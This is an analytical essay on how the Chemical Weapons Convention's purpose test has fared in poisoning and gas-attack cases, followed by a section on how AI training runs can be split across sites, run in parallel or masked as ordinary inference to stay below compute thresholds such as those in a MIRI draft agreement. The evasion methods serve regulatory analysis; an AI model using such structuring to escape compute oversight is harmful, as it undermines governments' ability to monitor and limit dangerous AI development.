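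Chlorine is not on a Schedule and is not an organic chemical, so no threshold in the table applies to the waterworks or its supplier. In 1998 a British, American and Canadian task force named 21 high-hazard industrial chemicals. Only three of them are on a Schedule: phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and phosphorus trichloride. Of the other 18, only formaldehyde and ethylene oxide belong to the unscheduled organic group. A weapons programme using any of the remaining 16 could make thousands of tonnes without crossing a declaration threshold.

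The treaty makes governments responsible for what the lists and thresholds leave out. Each state must ensure that people in its territory make, hold and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, whether or not the chemicals are on a Schedule. To do this, it needs a law that makes violations a crime and officials who can find them. Pearson reported in 2002 that only about 46 per cent of member states had told the OPCW about such criminal laws. Some of the others may have had laws they had not reported, but five years after the treaty came into force, the OPCW could not show that even half its members had the basic legal means to apply the criterion.

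A country can have a law without having a way to find offenders. In its report for 1999, the British authority acknowledged that National Authorities needed to consider the question further. Its report for 2003 was the first with a separate section on the general purpose criterion, and described a meeting about how Britain regulated chemicals overall. The next report mentioned a seminar for industry and universities. Pearson welcomed this attention, but Britain had been slow to start, given that it already had a Chemical Weapons Act.

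Pearson proposed that governments use the information their safety and environmental regulators already collect. The European Union, for instance, had an inventory of 100,195 substances on its market between 1971 and 1981, and companies had since notified it of about 2,000 more. Its regulators also gathered data on existing chemicals and assessed their risks. An official who knows how much of a chemical the country normally uses, and why, can more easily notice an order that makes no sense. But regulators collected this information to prevent poisoning and pollution by honest companies. It would help less against a customer with a plausible business and a false account of what it was buying.

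### The price of affordable inspection

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board in effect replied to Robinson in its report to the 2003 review conference, which Pearson quotes. It called the distinction between scheduled and unscheduled chemicals "a regulatory matter" and said that some unscheduled chemicals would pose a risk if misused, wherever states drew the line. The board considered some risk unavoidable if verification was to remain acceptable, feasible and affordable. It added that scientific advances would change the risk, so states needed to keep it under review.

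This is a sound defence of limited lists. Adding every toxic chemical would overwhelm the OPCW with declarations, most of them about ordinary commerce. But the board also described international verification as a complement to governments' own duty to regulate toxic chemicals. Its argument therefore holds only if National Authorities monitor what international inspectors don't cover, and Robinson and Pearson doubted that enough authorities did.

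Inspections are infrequent above the thresholds too. The Verification Annex caps each country's yearly inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic sites at three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 can receive 20. At that rate, inspectors would need 50 years to visit all 1,000 sites once. In *Preventing chemical weapons as sciences converge* (2018), Crowley, Shang and Dando called for many more visits to unscheduled plants, aimed at the multipurpose ones that posed the greatest risk.

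Routine inspections of Schedule 3 sites are also fairly limited. The government gets at least 120 hours (five days) of notice, and the inspection may last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors concentrate on the declared plant and need the state's agreement to see records or most other parts of the site. These limits protect trade secrets and keep costs down, but the notice period also gives a company time to hide evidence of a violation.

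When the advisory board discussed affordable verification in 2003, it was considering how far the lists should reach. Money has since become a more pressing constraint, and the OPCW now has trouble paying for its existing work. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told staff in November 2026 that operational activities would pause in December.

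### Challenge inspections

A government that suspects another of hiding a weapon can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection. No list or threshold limits this power, so it could reach an undeclared workshop or one of the ten 24-tonne sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out the main steps, and the Verification Annex adds details about access:

1. The suspicious government should first try to settle the matter by consultation, whenever possible. The other state has ten days to answer a request for clarification. However, the accuser may go straight to a challenge.
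2. It sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The request must identify the place and give the information behind the suspicion.
3. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and begins preparations. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.
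4. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry, such as an airport. It must then let the team into the site within 108 hours of that arrival.
5. The team has up to 84 hours to inspect, unless both sides agree to more. The accused state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, for example by covering equipment or restricting access to a room, but must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.
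6. The team reports what it found and how well the state cooperated, and all member states receive the report. The council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the procedure. An abusive accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

The voting rule favours inspection, because the team goes if the council is divided or does nothing. An accused state with a dozen loyal allies on the council cannot stop an inspection, but those allies could have blocked every request if three-quarters of the council had to approve it. The timetable is weaker. The state gets only twelve hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, but it may then have another four and a half days before it must open the site. That is enough time to move a few flasks but not to move a factory. The treaty lets inspectors monitor the site's exits while they wait.

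No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). This is probably still true in late 2026, as a first request in 29 years would be major news. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) proposed one after a deadly attack on the Syrian town of Douma, and described such an inspection as "uncharted territory". Member states have instead asked the OPCW for specially arranged missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

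Some of the obstacles are practical. Pearson reported in 2002 that practice inspections had revealed significant logistical problems. In its 2025 update, the OPCW counted 51 member states that had still not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 that had given it no information about radio frequencies. States could fix these problems with paperwork, so the problems are unlikely to explain why nearly three decades have passed without a request.

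The political risks probably explain more. An accuser has to reveal at least some of its evidence, which may expose an informant or a surveillance method. It also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find only a legitimate chemical in a reasonable quantity. The threat of a challenge may still have deterred some governments, though nobody can measure how many, and each year without a request makes it less convincing. A state also has to suspect something before it can request a challenge. If a government spread a weapons programme over ten small sites, another state would have to discover at least one before it could tell the inspectors where to go.

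## What the purpose test has caught, missed and stretched to cover

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the record of the general purpose criterion comes from gas attacks, poisonings, defectors and a few criminal trials. Most of the chemicals in these cases were not on any Schedule at the time, which makes the cases a good test of what the criterion adds to a list. Some were listed, such as the VX that attackers used to murder Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017.

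### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus nearly led to American air strikes. It declared around 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them precursors, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS). At the end of August 2014 the OPCW announced that all the chemicals in the most dangerous category had been destroyed. By then Syrian helicopters were dropping chlorine on rebel areas.

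Syria did not have to report the chlorine it held for ordinary uses, because the gas is not on any Schedule. According to The Trench, none of the treaty's negotiators believed anyone would again choose chlorine as a weapon. The purpose test covered it anyway, because dropping a toxic gas on people is not a permitted purpose. Chlorine gave the government a weapon that it could buy openly and that inspectors did not count, but using it was just as illegal as using sarin, and it is much less deadly.

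Investigators established all of this after the attacks. An OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed chlorine attacks from 2014 onwards, and a joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for several of them before Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. The member states then gave the OPCW the job of identifying those responsible for attacks in Syria. They suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation in 2021. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

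These findings can take many years. In January 2026 the OPCW reported on an attack in October 2016, in which a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people. The government responsible had fallen more than a year before the report. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives the standard of proof as "reasonable grounds".

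The weapons would probably have been hard to find before the attacks, because a country at war still needs chlorine to treat its water, and a cylinder meant for a waterworks looks the same as one meant for an attack. Attackers may not even need to acquire the gas in advance. In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq seized lorries carrying chlorine for water treatment to Baghdad and blew them up in a series of suicide attacks. There was no weapons factory to find, and the EUISS brief points out that the attacks ended when the Iraqi government stopped the shipments.

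Inspectors may need insiders to tell them when a state is keeping ordinary equipment for a weapons programme. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts who had worked for the former Syrian government told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders, which might count as chemical weapons, at a military base near Aleppo. Security concerns delayed the OPCW team's visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The team visited the scrapyard and saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

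The lists did not solve the problem of concealment either, because a government willing to hide a listed chemical can evade declaration rules as well as a purpose test. The OPCW has said that Syria's former government withheld information about its chemical weapons programme, which may have involved more than 100 locations. Only seven of 26 open questions about Syria's declarations had been resolved by March 2026, and samples from one site visited in November 2025 contained signs of nerve agents.

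### Nerve agents that were not yet listed

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the finding. The Convention's Schedules did not then list any Novichok, but the agent still counted as a chemical weapon because smearing it on Skripal's front door served no purpose the Convention permits.

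The Skripals survived. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman with no connection to them, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that had held the agent. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. A British public inquiry found in December 2025 that President Putin had personally ordered the operation, according to the UK government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*. Britain responded by sanctioning the entire GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia has always denied involvement.

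The attack led the member states to add several families of chemicals to Schedule 1 in November 2019, through one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The additions took effect in June 2020. According to SIPRI, they resulted in new declarations, with inspections to follow for facilities that worked with the agents. Poisoning someone with a Novichok was already unlawful, but listing gave the OPCW a right to know about laboratories that made one for research or protection.

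Even that right would have helped little in Salisbury. The EUISS brief estimates that the Salisbury and Kuala Lumpur operations each needed only a few grams of agent. Because research laboratories have a 100-gram allowance, the declaration system could miss enough agent for several murders even if every declaration were honest, and a state planning a murder would not declare the agent anyway.

About ten weeks after the new entries took effect, Alexei Navalny, the leading opponent of President Putin, fell ill on a flight in Siberia. Doctors in Berlin suspected a nerve agent, laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found one, and the OPCW confirmed their conclusion on 6 October (Masterson, 2020, *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds*). The substance in Navalny's blood closely resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not itself on the list.

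There is no evidence that the poisoners chose a variant to get around the list, and it would have been a poor reason, since poisoning Navalny breaks the treaty whether or not the chemical is listed. Whoever made the substance may simply have used what the laboratory had. That October, Britain sanctioned GosNIIOKhT, the Moscow institute where Soviet chemists had worked on the Novichoks. Other member states formally questioned Russia through the OPCW but did not get an account that satisfied them.

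### Epibatidine

Navalny recovered in Germany, returned to Russia in January 2021 and was immediately arrested. He died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024, and Russia attributed his death to natural causes. Two years later, five governments said he had been killed with epibatidine, a poison from the skin of a South American frog. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says national laboratories "conclusively confirmed" the toxin in samples from Navalny.

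The laboratories could show that the toxin was there, but not who had put it there or why, so the governments relied on circumstantial evidence for both. Epibatidine does not occur naturally in Russia, the reported symptoms fitted poisoning, and the Russian state had Navalny in its custody and had a motive to kill him. The Czech Republic (2026) addressed purpose most directly, telling the OPCW's Executive Council that there was no plausible harmless explanation for the toxin's presence. Nobody offered a permitted purpose, so the exemption did not apply.

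Russia argued that epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW could not consider the matter, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The toxin is not on any of the treaty's Schedules. But Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, replied to the five governments on 2 March that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, took the same view of the treaty's scope in Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, although he thought epibatidine unsuitable for a battlefield.

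Arias's reading fits the text far better, because the definition of a toxic chemical mentions neither the Schedules nor the battlefield. The EUISS brief had already noted that Russia now reads the ban as if it stopped at the Schedules, though Russia did not read it that way while the treaty was being negotiated. Russia's objection would have been a good one if the ban had been a list.

The five governments' statement accuses Russia of breaking both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, which also covers toxins and bans the same act under a nearly identical purpose test. They could have complained under either treaty, but they took the case to the OPCW because the Chemical Weapons Convention has procedures for investigating it, as Barry de Vries explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026).

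The facts remain in dispute. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative at the OPCW, rejected the accusation in February. He suggested in TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results* that someone could have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples during their long stay in the West. Agreement among five countries' laboratories makes an error in the chemistry unlikely. It is weaker evidence against tampering, because all five could have correctly analysed samples that someone had contaminated earlier. Russia has offered no evidence of tampering, which would have required deliberate fraud. But the OPCW had itself confirmed the laboratory findings of 2018 and 2020, and a similar check would have strengthened the five countries' finding.

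The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, urged the five governments to request such a check (FDD, 2026). They instead asked Russia for clarification through the Executive Council, a milder procedure. Russia replied on 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). The accusers evidently found the reply unconvincing, because sanctions followed in July.

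On 3 July the European Union sanctioned six Russians involved in developing epibatidine, according to Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541* (2026). Three days later Britain sanctioned seven people and two institutes, one of them a military medical centre. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* says that one of the seven, GosNIIOKhT's director Vladimir Kondratyev, co-authored a paper on testing epibatidine that focused on its toxicity. For each name, the British foreign ministry's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) claims "reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement in prohibited activity. That standard is enough for British sanctions but well short of what a criminal court would need. Russia denies that it killed Navalny.

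The Insider's *Toxin used to poison Alexei Navalny was synthesized at the same institute* reports that GosNIIOKhT staff published a method for making epibatidine in 2013, more than ten years before Navalny's death. The public paper was a clue, but it did not prove a weapons programme. Chemists had been making the toxin since the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, and gave up because the gap between a useful dose and a deadly one was too small. An institute with a history in nerve agents deserved harder questions about its interest in a failed painkiller that is more toxic than VX. But it could have answered that it was doing medical or protective research, and a few grams would have been consistent with either.

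Inspectors were unlikely to ask what the epibatidine was for. It contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, so only the 200-tonne declaration threshold for unscheduled organic chemicals applied to it. Below that threshold, the National Authority is responsible for checking purposes, and here it belongs to the government under suspicion.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The largest known violation of a purpose test was the Soviet biological weapons programme, which breached the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union helped write that treaty and became one of the three governments that keep its official text, along with Britain and the United States. Around the time it signed, it was expanding its biological weapons work. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which appeared to make vaccines and other medical products but hid military research on diseases such as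 anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

Ken Alibek, who ran a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and emigrated to the United States in 1992, later said that the plant could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a year of war. No vaccine programme needs that, so both the type and the quantity of agent would clearly have failed the purpose test if anyone outside had been able to see them.

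The first public sign came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused Moscow of a breach the following year, but the treaty gave it no right to send inspectors, and the Soviet Union had a veto on the Security Council. Some Western scientists found the meat explanation believable. In 1994, 15 years after the outbreak, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and colleagues published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound on the same day.

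The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed that year to further visits, but these broke down in the mid-1990s before outsiders had seen the main military laboratories.

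A list of banned agents would not have worked any better. The negotiators would have put anthrax and plague at the top of any list, and the Soviet government would still have hidden its work on them. The main problem was that the treaty provided no way to inspect the buildings, but the purpose test may have made hiding somewhat easier, because fermenters and dangerous bacteria also have peaceful uses. A ban on all large fermenters would have given visitors something obvious to look for, though it would also have closed factories that make vaccines and antibiotics.

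### Two poisoners in court

National criminal laws repeat the purpose test, so courts have to interpret it. Prosecutors rarely use these laws, and mostly against individuals with small amounts of poison.

In 2014 a bank worker in London admitted trying to obtain abrin, a plant toxin similar to ricin, from a dealer in Florida who sold it through a hidden online market. American agents investigating the dealer passed the buyer's details to the British police. Abrin is not on any of the Convention's Schedules. The prosecutors used Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974, which makes it a crime to acquire a toxin of a type and in a quantity that have no peaceful justification.

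They also charged her with attempting to murder her mother, but the jury acquitted her. The judge sentenced her to three years in prison for the toxin offence. The two results are compatible because the test under the act, as under the biological treaty, is whether the toxin had a peaceful justification, not whether the buyer meant to kill. A private customer with a vial of abrin has no such justification. Because she pleaded guilty to the toxin offence, no court had to rule on the act's wording, so the case is more useful as an example of what the law can do than as a precedent for interpreting it.

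The opposite happened in an American case. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her husband was the father of her best friend's child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, on Amazon. On at least 24 occasions she spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend could see the chemicals and avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it under the tap. Local police did nothing, but postal inspectors eventually put up cameras and caught Bond.

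Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon, under the law that carries out the convention in the United States. A court sentenced her to six years. The statute copies the treaty's definition and, read literally, it covered her actions, because both substances were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. All nine Supreme Court justices still ruled for her in 2014, though for different reasons.

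In *Bond v. United States*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of the justices. He doubted that a treaty born of war crimes and terrorism had anything to do with Bond's assault, but said the court needed to interpret only the statute, not the treaty. In the American system ordinary crime belongs to the states, so federal courts look for a clear sign that Congress meant to intrude before they read a law that way, and Roberts found none. He reasoned that the statute's definition of a chemical weapon was so broad that a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess one. He accepted that Bond's chemicals might be chemical weapons if someone used them on a city's water supply.

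Justice Antonin Scalia thought this badly misread the text. In his view, Bond had toxic chemicals and her purpose was not peaceful, so she had broken the act: "End of statutory analysis, I would have thought." He would have overturned her conviction because he thought Congress had no constitutional power to apply the act to her. He also objected that the majority had replaced a broad rule with a vague one, leaving people to guess whether a chemical was "of the sort that an ordinary person would associate with instruments of chemical warfare".

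Scalia read the text more accurately, though Roberts had a point about the result. A definition that covers every toxic chemical and every harmful purpose will cover many cases its drafters never had in mind, and a judge faced with one as minor as a burned thumb will look for a way to exclude it. The ruling did little harm in this case, since Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault. It also rests on American federalism, so courts elsewhere have less reason to follow it. But it shows how a purpose clause can become narrower when a treaty is carried into national law. Arias's statement of March 2026, that using any toxic chemical to harm people makes it a chemical weapon, would clearly cover what Bond put on the doorknob, but the Supreme Court of one of the treaty's most important members had refused to go that far.

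### Law enforcement as a permitted purpose

Nobody defended the purpose in the poisoning cases. Disputes are harder when a government admits using a chemical but says its purpose was permitted. The law enforcement exemption leaves room for such claims because the treaty doesn't define law enforcement, except to say that it includes domestic riot control.

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an anaesthetic aerosol, stormed the building and killed the militants. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the gas. Russia's health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid. British chemists later tested samples from survivors and found traces of carfentanil and remifentanil, two related drugs that were not on any of the Convention's Schedules.

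Freeing hostages is law enforcement in any normal sense, so the objection has to rest on the types-and-quantities test, much as it did with nerve gas for catching escaped prisoners. The question under that test is whether a drug with so small a margin between the dose that causes sleep and the dose that kills was the right type for a crowded theatre. Russia could reply that the militants had explosives and might have killed everyone. The treaty offered no agreed way to settle this, and no OPCW body found that Russia had broken the treaty.

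The member states took 19 years to give an answer, and it applies only to future use. In December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia voted against. The decision covers only aerosols, so it does not affect a vet's dart or a doctor's injection, and it does not directly address research. It is also an interpretation adopted over objections, so states that voted against it may feel free to keep their own.

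Still, the decision ruled out a whole class of chemicals for one use while letting hospitals keep using the same drugs. A list would have had to name each opioid, and chemists can make new ones quickly. The purpose test alone had left each government to judge its own police.

OPCW teams visited Ukraine three times at its request and confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in battlefield samples in several instances. Police may lawfully use CS, but using it as a method of warfare breaks the treaty, so finding a CS grenade on a battlefield is strong evidence of its purpose. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of chemical attacks, and the UK government blames Russia in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom* (2026). The OPCW has not named a perpetrator, and Arias told the council that the organisation's standing mandate to identify perpetrators covers only Syria.

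### Reach and early warning

In every chemical case, the purpose test covered chemicals that the lists did not, including two kinds of poison that the drafters had not foreseen anyone using. Where it failed, it did so because a national court was reluctant to apply it to a petty crime. Its opponents have had to either argue that the treaty's meaning is narrower than its wording or deny the facts.

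The purpose test has a poor record of early warning. In the abrin case, an investigation of a seller allowed investigators to intervene before any proven harm. Western governments learned of the Soviet programme from a defector before any war in which Moscow might have used it, but some 15 years after the programme had begun to grow. In the other cases, the evidence came from victims, survivors or samples collected after an attack.

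These cases can't show how often the test works, because they include only discovered violations. They leave out any government that dropped a weapons plan for fear of breaking the treaty, and any that has kept its programme secret.

| Case | On a list at the time? | How it came to light | Before or after use? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological programme, 1970s to 1992 | The treaty has no list | Anthrax leak in 1979; defector in 1989 | Before any proven use in war, but years into the programme | Russian admission in 1992; visits that later broke down |
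| Moscow theatre, 2002 | No | Russia acknowledged using a gas | After | No finding of a breach; 2021 decision against such aerosols |
| Bond, 2006–07 | No | The victim's complaints and postal cameras | After | Conviction, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2014 |
| Abrin order in London, 2014 | No | American investigation of the seller | Before any proven harm | Three years in prison |
| Chlorine in Syria, from 2014 | No | Victims, witnesses and OPCW investigations | After | Government named as responsible; voting rights suspended |
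| Novichok in Salisbury, 2018 | No; such agents added in 2019 | Two people collapsed | After | Expulsions, sanctions, new Schedule 1 entries |
| Navalny, 2020 | No, though close relatives were | Illness, then laboratory tests | After | Sanctions; formal questions to Russia |
| Navalny, 2024 | No | Tests that five governments announced in 2026 | After | Request for clarification; EU and British sanctions; Russian denial |
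| CS in Ukraine, during the current war | No | Battlefield samples | After | OPCW confirmed the chemical but named no perpetrator |

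## How training can be split or disguised below a compute threshold

A company that spreads 240 tonnes of a chemical over ten sites may not have to declare any of the sites, but the Chemical Weapons Convention still bans all of the chemical if it is meant for a weapon. Today's AI laws contain no such ban, so a developer who splits a training run over ten sites avoids the whole rule in practice if each part looks small and nobody connects the parts.

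*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) defines compute structuring as splitting or modifying computing work "for the purpose of avoiding regulation". The term comes from "structuring" bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements. The purpose matters because companies also split training for ordinary reasons, and a regulator who treated every split run as evasion would wrongly accuse them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. One reason to do this is that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and few sites can supply that much.

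### The limits in the MIRI draft

Developers have more reason to structure their computing under a ban than under a reporting duty. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains such a ban. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The MIRI draft has four main limits:

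| What the draft measures | Limit | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| A training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| A set of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Duty to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility |

The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and one H100-equivalent is the capacity to do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A set of chips above the limit is a "covered chip cluster". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

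The ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the figure is low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. The limit for existing models is lower still because many of them are available for anyone to download. An agreement could not stop people from using these models, but it might stop them from making large changes to them.

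The limit on chips is meant to support the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed, and reach half of their theoretical maximum. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, the owner of an undeclared site could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

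### Successive, parallel and disguised training

Seferis and Fist describe three forms of compute structuring. In the simplest, a developer splits a training run into successive jobs, each starting from the previous job's partly trained parameters. The developer may use a different account or cloud company for each job. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economical form because the training itself hardly changes. It is also the form most similar to splitting a large bank deposit into $9,000 deposits to stay below a reporting threshold.

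Splitting a training run into successive jobs is hard to regulate because fine-tuning also starts from existing parameters. A hospital does this when it adapts a downloaded model to its medical notes, as does a developer running the fourth part of a hidden training run. A rule against successive jobs therefore has to define when a later job counts together with an earlier one.

A developer can also run the parts at the same time, using several accounts or sites. Each trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data and periodically exchanges updates with the others, so that the copies develop together. This technique is standard inside large data centres, but it used to require very fast connections because the copies exchanged updates after every step. Kryś and colleagues report that newer methods often reduce this communication by a factor of 500, which may make the technique practical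 over ordinary internet connections. If the developer rents from several cloud companies, each company sees only its own part of the training.

The remaining form is masking, where a developer makes training look like other work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model or simulating the weather. Masking doesn't reduce the number of operations, but it can evade rules that treat different kinds of computing differently, as the current thresholds and the MIRI draft all do. Under the draft, owners may keep running existing models on monitored chips, so a training run that passed for ordinary use would avoid the training limits.

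Training can look like ordinary use of a model even when nobody disguises it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many trial answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better kinds of answer more likely. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that for Prime Intellect's model INTELLECT-2, the machines that wrote the trial answers used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. An inspector who looked only at the pattern of activity might mistake most of this run for ordinary use.

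Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could probably detect all three forms if they combined their records. But a detector can only flag jobs that seem to belong together, and the law must still specify whether that matters.

### Why a limit on each site fails

The 16-chip limit slows down a developer with one site, which would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Two such sites would need one year, and ten would need about ten weeks, if splitting the work lost no efficiency. In practice it does, and Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. A developer can make up for the loss with more time or more chips, at greater expense.

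In the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concluded from a simulation that sites below the 16-chip limit could together exceed 10^24 FLOP. The simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments, so its results are less certain for the largest runs. But the MIRI limit is low enough that real projects have already come close to it.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, a model trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable chips could join or leave the project without approval. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the amount at which the MIRI ban begins. On standard tests it was broadly competitive with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size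 trained conventionally on nearly twice as much data.

Covenant-72B is good evidence that slow connections no longer prevent a training run of this size, but weaker evidence that a developer could hide one. The project recruited participants publicly and expected each to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. That is about 18 H100-equivalents, so even the smallest site would have been slightly over the MIRI limit.

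How worrying this is depends on the threshold. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models, so they would need more than five years to catch up even if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that such projects will gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

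That is somewhat reassuring for California, whose threshold is 10^26 operations, but much less so for the parties to an agreement that bans training above 10^24. Covenant-72B would have needed only about twice as much compute to cross the lower threshold, and at a growth rate of 20-fold a year, compute doubles in about three months. A low threshold covers more models, but it also bans runs that groups of small sites could carry out together.

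Some critics conclude that governments should not try to regulate compute at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the sceptic Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which governments could regulate only by controlling distributed computing as a whole. This argument goes too far for the largest models because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips but not how many they need, and the leading companies will still benefit from having vast numbers of them. Mueller's objection is stronger against a limit of 16 chips, because a regulator enforcing it would have to look for equipment that fits in an ordinary building.

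### Counting chips together

Rules can counter splitting by adding the parts up, as the MIRI draft does for chips. Under its definition, a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster if the chips are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition applies at any distance and connection speed, so twenty small sites that train one model together are one cluster, and all of their chips should be in declared facilities. The draft also forbids governments from breaking up clusters to escape the definition.

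A rule like this settles what is legal but does not help anyone find the other 19 sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft already banned this kind of distributed training, and that the ban was hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI has since added a limit on the chips' memory, which makes spreading a run across sites more expensive.

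The wording also seems to miss some training that moves from one site to another. Suppose one site trains a model for a month and passes the parameters to a second site, which continues the work. The two sites never train at the same time and need no network between them, since someone could carry the parameters over on a disk. It would be hard to describe them as "networked to perform workloads together".

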